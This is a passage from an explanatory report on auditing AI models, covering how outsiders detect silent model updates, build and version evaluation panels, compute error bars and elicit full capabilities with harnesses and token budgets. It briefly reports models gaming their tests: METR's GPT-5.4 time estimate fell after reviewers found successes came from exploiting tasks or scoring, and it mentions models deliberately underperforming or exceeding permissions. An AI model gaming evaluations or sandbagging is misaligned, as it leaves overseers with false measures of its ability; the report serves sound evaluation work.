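Fingerprinting assumes that the company doesn't treat the auditor's prompts specially. A company that recognises them could tune a new version to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and changing them from time to time. If the answers to the secret prompts change but the answers to the public ones don't, the company may have adapted to the public set. The auditor would also have to vary accounts and locations so that the checks look like normal traffic. A match is still only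 statistical evidence that the model is the same.

### Tracking token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. For example, an update might lower a token's probability from 62 to 58 percent, usually without changing the visible answer.

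The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the servers process each request together with other people's. The method therefore averages several samples. If ā is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier or later samples, the test statistic is

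S = (1/n) Σ |ā*ᵢ*(earlier) − ā*ᵢ*(later)|,

the average shift across all *n* tokens seen. To judge whether S is large, the method shuffles the earlier and later samples together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a shift at least as large.

They tested it on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some changed by only one step of further training on one conversation. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

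| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large. The prices cover one sample per prompt each hour, and the tests compared ten samples with ten others, so confirming a change at these prices would take some hours. The method was also much worse at detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and changes the weights very little.

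Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but no provider confirmed any. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so some of the 37 may have been harmless.

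The method's biggest limitation is that only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Companies can also obstruct it. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A company that recognised the letter "x" as a monitoring request could store the old probabilities and return those. The method would also miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a limit on its length.

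A follow-up needs only the chosen tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature τ, a model with scores z_A and z_B for the two tokens picks them with odds

P(A) / P(B) = e^((z_A − z_B)/τ).

If tokens A and B have equal scores, each appears half the time. If τ is 0.001 and an update raises z_A by only 0.01, the odds of A over B become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so B almost never appears. On a prompt where A already scored clearly higher, the same update would have no visible effect.

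To find tied prompts, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give different answers. A later check needs only three samples for each of five prompts. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five prompts and hourly checks, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only tokens cost $67 to reach 0.88.

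The researchers found tied prompts on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. On a separate set of 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The notice is useful confirmation, although the change was very large.

### What companies disclose

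An auditor can often detect that something has changed, but may still be unable to connect a published safety test to the model now in use. Abraham and Bucknall examined this problem by scoring nine AI developers on 29 questions about version names, change notices, safety tests and similar matters, and seven hosting companies on a shorter set. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and used only evidence that any outsider could check, recording more than 270 items. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

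The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta the fewest with 8. The individual questions are more informative:

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to pin a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general name leads to | 2 of 9 |
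| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to trace an API answer back to the safety report for that version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't say which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest to linking its scores to an exact version. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Using the highest figures is sensible for estimating what the model could do at worst, but they don't describe the version that customers use.

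None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot used. Far fewer companies documented changes in behaviour than documented new launches. The paper says in one place that four of nine documented behaviour changes, and in another that three of nine did.

Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but five of those only prohibit using the service to compete, which might or might not apply to an auditor. The sixth, Cohere, bans benchmarking outright as well as competitive use, although it had the highest score as a percentage of applicable questions.

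The study measures what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence of secret changes. A company might keep excellent internal records and show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Small differences in the totals also mean little, because there was only one scorer. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples and found none.

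### What a version lock can promise

Open weights make it possible to identify the exact version tested. Anyone can store the file, check its hash and repeat the tests years later, even if the developer has gone out of business. Answers may still vary with the hardware and software, so the manifest has to include those. An audit of the downloaded weights also doesn't automatically apply to a hosted service, which may run the model at a different precision. Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served gpt-oss-120b, but Groq did not.

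For a hosted model, an auditor can promise that the findings apply to the recorded configuration at the recorded time. If the company stores the weights and agrees to report changes, and the auditor keeps monitoring the API, the auditor can add that nobody has reported or detected a change since. This doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially if the company wants to hide a change. Cryptographic attestation could extend the promise to individual answers, but only for the parts of the system it covers.

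A product that routes requests among several models is the hardest to lock, because its behaviour can change while every model stays the same. Suppose one model exceeds its permissions in 1 percent of runs and another in 6 percent. If the router sends 90 percent of requests to the first, the product's rate is 1.5 percent. If the company later splits requests evenly to save money, the rate rises to 3.5 percent. These rates assume that both models receive similar requests, but a router usually sends them different kinds, and an attacker might learn how to reach the second model every time.

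When a product routes requests between models, the auditor has to keep each model and the routing rules fixed during the test, and record which model gave each answer. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer whose API reveals how it routed a request, so this information has to come from the company's logs. Without those logs, the auditor can only report how the product as a whole behaved on the days of the test.

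## Building a test panel that others can repeat

To check a reported result, such as a score of 60 percent for the flaw-finding model, a second auditor needs the exact version of the model, the tasks, the scoring rules and the settings of the run. An evaluation panel keeps the last three together under one version number.

Official guidance on building panels is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft in January 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide that builds on it, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers capability tests that software can score. It leaves out propensity and safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

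### Deciding what to measure

"Finding software flaws" could mean noticing that something is wrong, explaining it, or writing an attack that exploits it. A model might be good at noticing flaws but very bad at exploiting them, so the International Network recommends measuring such components separately and stating what the panel leaves out. A usable definition might be that the model finds a flaw in a real program of up to 50,000 lines, within two hours and without hints. Critics can then dispute specific terms, for example by objecting that real attackers take longer than two hours.

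The network also warns that wanting to automate scoring can change what people measure. Software can easily check whether an attack crashes a program, but it can't easily judge an explanation of a design mistake. A panel of only crashes would be easy to run but would miss design mistakes.

The auditor then needs a sample of tasks. Ideally, the auditor lists the flaws that fit the definition, groups them by programming language and type, and draws some at random from each group. In practice, people often take what is easy to collect. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 tasks from only 12 open-source projects, all written in Python, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A high score is evidence of skill on similar Python projects, but weak evidence of skill on a bank's forty-year-old accounting software.

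### Checking that the tasks work

Some broken tasks reject correct answers and others accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common causes, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, missing files, unreliable services, and solutions left in the test environment. An auditor can catch many of these by asking a specialist to solve each task with only the information the model will get. The auditor then gives the scorer that solution, a different correct one, and a plausible wrong one. This is slow and specialists are expensive, which may be why even well-known panels have had many faults.

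In a SWE-bench task, the model reads a report of a problem in a program and changes the code to fix it, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people had checked. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised developers to stop relying on it. OpenAI had examined the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those (about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

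If correct solutions always failed on those 82 tasks, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so some of the apparent slowdown may have come from the tests. Because the audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, it is a poor way to find tasks that accept bad solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. If that estimate holds for the public tasks, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Perhaps some tests were too lenient or the model had already learned what they required, but either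 way, high scores don't rule out serious faults in a panel.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar history, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. These 147 problems are 42 percent of the original 350, the same percentage that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

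AI models may become very useful for finding such mistakes. An auditor should still have people confirm each correction, especially if the model that proposed it will later take the test.

### Secret tasks and public checking

Contamination means that a model has already seen the tasks, their answers or close variants, usually in its training data. It can also happen during the test if the model finds the answer online. Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. If the flaw-finding model can recite the official repair when given only a program's name, the auditor should drop that task. A model that can't recite the repair may still have learned from it, so passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it.

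Keeping tasks secret reduces contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding broken ones. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems are public, so few people outside Epoch could have noticed the errors in the rest. Publishing tasks doesn't guarantee careful checking. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit came a year and a half after the benchmark's release.

"Private" also needs a definition. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns them and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 questions. Readers comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's should know that the test was less private for OpenAI, although this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

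A public body with no model to promote could hold the secret tasks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, beginning with models that process images as well as text. Readers then have to trust that NIST has checked the tasks properly.

For most panels, a sensible compromise is to publish a random tenth of the tasks, let several outside specialists inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each task once it is no longer used. The public tenth has to be random because readers will get too good an impression of the private tasks if the auditor publishes the best-made ones. With a random split, a model that later does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones before.

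Another option is to use mathematics problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems and asks models for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At first there is no answer to leak, so the whole panel can be public. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Based on the dates developers publish, Epoch AI found that every solution was more recent than the training data of any model it had tested. Later models may well have seen these solutions.

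Even this method depends on carefully written tasks. AI translated 18 of the 68 problem statements into Lean, and Epoch concedes that errors may remain. If a statement contains an error, a model could give a valid proof of it without solving the intended problem.

### Fixing the rules, piloting and freezing

The auditor next has to fix the conditions under which the model works. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project for reporting test results in a common form, asks developers to disclose these items so that others can reproduce a score:

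- decoding settings, such as temperature
- reasoning budget and maximum output length
- the harness, its version, and how it handles long contexts
- the test set
- the number of attempts

FrontierMath specifies its test conditions in detail. A model may use up to a million tokens per problem, but once it reaches 660,000 it has to submit an answer in its next message. Each piece of Python code it runs may run for up to 30 seconds. Another tester could use the same problems with half the token budget and report a lower score for the same model.

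The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the flaw-finding model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. If at least one success in five independent attempts counts as a pass, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Both figures are correct, but a customer who will run the model once needs the 30 percent figure.

A pilot tests the procedure on a few tasks before the auditor spends money on the full run. The International Network suggests comparing the pilot scores with published ones, because a large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model badly. The auditor can also use the pilot to improve prompts and settings, but only on tasks that are not in the final test. Otherwise the auditor will choose prompts that happen to suit the test, and the score will be too high. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes"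 in drawing out a model's capability.

The network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets, with perhaps two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, and they would suit a small panel badly. If an auditor has 200 tasks and reserves a quarter for the final score, that leaves only 50, and at a score of 60 percent the margin of error would be about ±14 points. An auditor with so few tasks would do better to write extra ones for tuning and keep all 200 for the final score.

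The pilot can also show how many times to run each task. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, compares how much average results differ between questions (V_between) with how much repeated answers to the same question differ (V_within). The reliability of an average over *n* runs is

G = V_between / (V_between + V_within / n).

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 therefore takes 4 × V_within / V_between runs. For 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, with a very wide margin of error. All the data concern brands that chatbots recommend, and Żatuchin has ties to a company that sells a product using the method. Still, the formula explains why the number of runs that suits one panel may not suit another.

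After the pilot, the auditor freezes the panel's tasks, scoring rules, prompts, settings and planned analysis. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and draft the results report before they start work on the model. An auditor with private tasks can publish a hash of the task files on the day of the freeze, so that an outside reviewer can later check that nobody dropped inconvenient tasks.

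During the run, the auditor keeps every input, answer and action, together with the version of the code, because average scores can hide how the model passed. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the scores at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The reviewers could not have corrected the estimate from a table of passes and failures. The auditor should publish the logs of public tasks in full. Outside specialists can read the logs of private tasks under the same confidentiality agreement that covers the tasks.

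### Checking an AI grader against people

Some answers, such as the flaw-finding model's explanation of a flaw, can't be scored by a simple rule. When there are thousands of them to judge, auditors usually give the job to another AI model, along with a written marking scheme. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the tested model, because models tend to favour their own kind of output. The order in which two answers are presented can also affect a grader's choice between them.

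The International Network wants evaluators to compare the AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. For example, people could mark 100 randomly chosen answers without seeing the AI's marks.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 62 | 10 |
| AI grader fails | 2 | 26 |

They agree on 88 answers. This sounds good, but two careless graders who passed most answers would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

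κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here the AI passes 72 percent of the answers and people pass 64 percent, so they would agree by chance on 0.72 × 0.64 + 0.28 × 0.36, or about 56 percent. Kappa is then 0.73. If people had passed 90 of 100 answers and the AI had passed all 100, they would have agreed 90 percent of the time, but kappa would be zero because the AI would have missed all ten bad answers.

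The table also shows that the AI passes too many answers, since its pass rate is 8 points higher than the human one. The auditor can subtract this difference from the AI's pass rate on a larger set. If the AI passes 70 percent of another 1,000 answers, the corrected rate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent, with a margin of error of about ±7 points. The 100 human marks alone would give 64 percent, ±9 points. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which the network mentions. It works only if the hand-marked answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the larger set.

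At least two people should mark each answer in the sample, because human markers also disagree. If two specialists agree on only 85 percent of explanations, auditors can't expect an automated grader to agree with them much more often, and the marking scheme probably needs work. The panel should also record the exact version of the grading model, because an update to it can change every score even if the tested model stays the same.

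### How precise a score is

Suppose the flaw-finding model solves 120 of 200 tasks, or 60 percent. With 200 other tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 113 or 128. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For tasks scored as pass or fail it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±6.8 points, so the interval runs from roughly 53 to 67 percent. Statisticians have used this formula for a long time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought it and several related ones to the testing of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that evaluators tended to report the highest number and ignore the uncertainty.

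The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. But the auditor may have taken five flaws from each of 40 programs, and a model that understands a program will tend to find several of its flaws. If results within a group of *m* tasks have correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

when ρ is 0.5. The standard error rises to 6 points and the interval to about ±11.8. The 200 tasks then give only as much information as 67 independent ones.

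Miller found effects of this size in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10 percent larger than the simple one. The auditor therefore has to calculate the correlation from the results and should report the number of programs as well as the number of tasks.

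Comparing two models takes far more tasks than most people expect. Suppose one model's true rate is 60 percent and another's is 3 points higher. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80 percent) and accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The number of independent tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.03²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one task. If each model gets its own tasks, V is about 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and each model needs about 4,200 tasks. If both models take the same tasks and their results correlate at 0.5, V falls to 0.24, and about 2,100 tasks are enough. The saving comes from comparing the models task by task, which removes much of the luck in which tasks the auditor drew. It costs nothing, so the auditor should use the same tasks for both models wherever possible.

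Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, partly because it assumes that scores don't vary randomly from run to run. The number should be about 727, because the variances and correlation Miller gives make V equal to 1/12, not 1/9. Pass-or-fail scores vary much more than the scores in that example, so the larger numbers above are a better guide for most audits.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a panel of a given size can reliably detect, which is about 10 points for 200 shared tasks. A panel of that size may still be useful for deciding whether a model has a skill at all, but not for ranking two good models.

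### Two meanings of accuracy

The ±6.8 points describe how well the score represents all tasks of the same kind. Some readers care only about the 200 tasks on the panel. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report from February 2026, calls performance on the panel benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider population of tasks generalised accuracy. If the model gave the same result on every task each time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 60 percent, but its generalised accuracy would still be uncertain by ±6.8 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the panel while the auditor has no good evidence that they differ on other tasks. An audit normally needs generalised accuracy, because customers will give the model new programs.

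NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together. In a simple version,

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the task,

where P is the chance of success. NIST applied the method to 22 AI models on three well-known tests and often got narrower confidence intervals than with simple averages. The method requires more assumptions about the tasks, though the auditor can check some of them.

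An auditor could also use the difficulty estimates to choose tasks for a second inspection, such as one that nearly every strong model fails. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the estimates had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and AI models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may have been wrong.

The same analysis can separate variation between questions from variation across repeated runs of the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about tables of data, results varied more from one question to the next, but a model tended to get the same result each time on a given question. Results on the same question were less consistent for problems about logical validity, so running each question several times would help more with those.

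### Randomness that remains at fixed settings

Identical prompts often produce different answers even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step. Computers round their calculations, and the order of the calculations can affect the rounding. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The number of requests that a server processes together can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one the model chooses and everything it writes afterwards.

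Setting the temperature to zero can also bias the score. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and one. At normal temperature, its average score is 67 percent. At zero, it always gives its more probable answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 75 percent. An auditor who used that score to judge how the product performs for customers at its normal temperature would overestimate its accuracy.

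It is better to keep the temperature that customers use and run each task several times. In another of Miller's examples, with pass-or-fail questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The auditor must average the runs for each task before calculating the standard error, because treating ten runs of 200 tasks as 2,000 independent results would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Rare behaviours need a different calculation, since an average over a few runs can easily miss them.

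### Repeating, reproducing and confirming

People may mean different things when they say a result "replicates." The easiest check is to repeat the run with the same panel, configuration and equipment. If the score moves from 60 to 61 percent, randomness is enough to explain it. If it falls to 45, the provider may have changed the model, or one of the runs may have gone wrong.

Reproducing a result in another laboratory can expose mistakes in the first auditor's software or equipment, and instructions that nobody wrote down. Before publishing its own scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, reproduced the numbers that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS ran OpenAI's coding agent inside a different testing framework, and found and fixed several faults in that framework. Small differences between laboratories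 may also matter. Epoch, for instance, uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because those are the ones it validated on its own equipment.

Neither check would reveal contamination. If the flaw-finding model had memorised 40 of the 200 solutions, every laboratory that ran the panel would get about the same inflated score. The auditor has to confirm the finding with new tasks that fit the original definition. Suppose the model scores 60 percent on the old panel and 45 percent on 200 new tasks. The margin of error on that 15-point drop is just under ±10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new tasks might be harder. To find out, the auditor could give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the old tasks became public. If the older model scores about the same on both sets, contamination is the more likely explanation.

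The first version of Żatuchin's paper reported reliability figures that matched the output of a synthetic data generator, because a later step in the published analysis code had replaced the real data. Anyone who reran that code would presumably have got the same wrong figures, but because it was public, readers could see exactly where the substitution happened. The revised version recalculates the results and withdraws the earlier advice on fixed numbers of runs.

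### New versions and old models

A panel has to change when people find broken tasks, when solutions leak, or when most models score close to the maximum. The International Network suggests three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes.

This convention comes from software and has a drawback for audits, because a bug fix can change scores a lot. For example, 135 corrections to FrontierMath's answer key changed the test substantially, though each one might look like a small repair. A better rule for an audit panel is to issue a new version for any change that could alter a score, and to compare scores across versions only after rerunning the models.

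Suppose an old model scored 50 percent on version 1 of a test and scores 58 percent on version 2, because the auditor has repaired some tasks that rejected correct answers. If a new model scores 64 percent on version 2, the real improvement is 6 points, not the 14 points found by comparing its score with the old model's score on version 1. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board on the corrected set, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch reran a selection of notable models on the new set and kept version 1 available.

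METR faced the same problem with its time horizon, which estimates how long a task can take people before a model's success rate on it falls to a chosen level. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and a different software framework. OpenAI cites the change as good practice because METR announced it and retested models under the new setup. If METR had tested only new models that way, nobody could have separated AI progress from the effect of the new tasks.

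METR corrected the new estimates within about two months. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published in March 2026, it described a fix that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A panel's version number should therefore cover the statistical analysis as well as the tasks, and a report that quotes a time horizon should give the date of the estimate.

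Good logs can make some reruns unnecessary. If only the answer key was wrong, the auditor can mark the stored answers again with the corrected key. If the wording of the task was wrong, the old answers are useless and the model has to try again, which may be impossible if the company has retired it. In that case, the auditor can run several other models on both versions to see roughly how far the revision moved their scores. The revision may have affected the retired model differently, so its old score should stay in the report, unconverted, under the old version number.

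## Testing what a model can do

A fixed panel makes a score repeatable, but the score may still understate what the model can do. The flaw-finding model might solve 60 percent of its tasks with basic tools and a small token allowance, but 80 percent with better tools and more tokens. A capability test therefore usually gives a lower bound on the model's ability.

A failed run doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A tool may have crashed, the tokens may have run out, or the model may have refused or deliberately underperformed.

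*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses this dependence on the setup in a formula. It writes the expected success rate as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B),

where M is the model, π is the protocol for organising its work, D is the set of tasks, I is the information it can see, E is the environment, H is the harness and B is the budget. A test estimates A for one combination of these. A claim about what the model can do concerns the highest A that a competent user could reach by varying the protocol, harness and budget within realistic limits. An auditor can try only a few combinations, so even the best of them may fall short of that maximum.

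### The claim determines the setup

The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 distinguishes three types of claim and recommends a setup for each.

| Claim | Setup | Question about the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest capability | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Can it break into a simulated company network? |
| Controlled comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen in advance | Is it better at this than last year's model? |
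| Safeguard strength | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the safeguards are meant to stop | Can a skilled customer get working break-in code despite the filters? |

Changing the harness can change a model's score. OpenAI cites CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, where switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed both performance and cost. For example, a flaw-finding model might solve 60 percent of its tasks on a standard harness and 90 percent on one its developer designed for it.

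The auditor should use the 60 percent score to compare the model with others tested on the standard harness. The 90 percent score is better evidence of what the model can do with good support. Comparing that score with another model's score on the standard harness would be unfair, but reporting only the lower score would understate the model's skill.

OpenAI is one of the companies that these evaluations examine, so its advice needs some scrutiny. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because customers are likely to use Codex, but it means that OpenAI supplies part of the test setup. The advice can also work against OpenAI's interests, since stronger elicitation can push a model over a danger threshold and oblige the company to restrict it. For safeguard tests, OpenAI rightly warns that too large a budget can exaggerate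 a problem. But the auditor should decide how well equipped the attacker is, because a company would benefit from assuming a weak one.

The playbook doesn't settle how to test propensity. OpenAI notes that a harness supporting longer tasks may also change the unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for.

### Finding a good harness

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long attack on a simulated network, the record of commands and results may fill the window. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on its simulated networks with compaction. Without it, an auditor might mistake a full context window for a lack of hacking skill.

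Harnesses also differ in whether they retry failed actions and which tools they offer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a suitable harness, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times independently on each task in a separate test set and check whether it had enough tokens.

The best way to find spurious failures is to read the transcripts. If the flaw-finding model issues a correct command and the tool returns nothing, the auditor should repair the tool and repeat the run. If the model misunderstands the program it is attacking, the failure is better evidence of its skill. Testing the model in both the developer's recommended harness and one the auditor controls also helps, because a large gap between the results shows that at least one harness is limiting the model's performance.

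### Token budgets and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how the token budget affects performance on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, according to OpenAI's playbook. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so that result was a lower bound.

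AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports similar effects on a broader set of hacking exercises. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the tasks. The length of task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability rose from roughly 2 hours of human work at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI also found that progress over the past year looked about 60 percent faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A small fixed budget can therefore understate both a model's skill and the improvement since the last audit.

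McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the main experiment behind these findings in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with the same simple harness, and added earlier results from two sets of cyber tests. Each run in the main experiment could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. The harness summarised old material when the context grew too long. The model received feedback on whether each submission was correct in half the runs, and only confirmation that its answer had been saved in the other half.

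Extra tokens helped substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics, command-line work and difficult academic questions. They helped much less on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where AISI says every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the pattern is more convincing because it appeared in several fields.

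Whether the model should receive feedback depends on the real task. Telling the model whether an exploit worked is realistic because someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once, whereas a person following a laboratory procedure may not learn of a mistake for days. With 999 submissions, feedback would also let a model pass a multiple-choice test by guessing, and McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their set of academic problems.

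An auditor can use a large token budget for one long run or several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that performance kept rising, but by less and less. Past a point that varied with the system and the task, starting a fresh session improved performance more than extending the old one. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a set of files that it gradually changes. Both approaches are therefore worth trying in the pilot.

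Evaluators should also report the cost of each attempt alongside the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3.3 attempts on average to succeed once, which may be affordable. This calculation assumes that failures cost only money, but a failed attack on a real company might also alert its security team.

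Very large token budgets can also waste money. AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises because runs that won't succeed continue for longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attacker would pay, but the model may be able to solve harder tasks with a much larger one.

### Refusals and safeguards

If the flaw-finding model solves 120 of 200 tasks, refuses 40 and fails 40, its score is 60 percent. Counting only the tasks it attempted gives 75 percent. If it could have solved every task it refused, the score would be 80 percent. An auditor who reports only the 60 percent mixes up the model's skill with its willingness to do the tasks, so OpenAI's playbook recommends stating how many results were affected by refusals.

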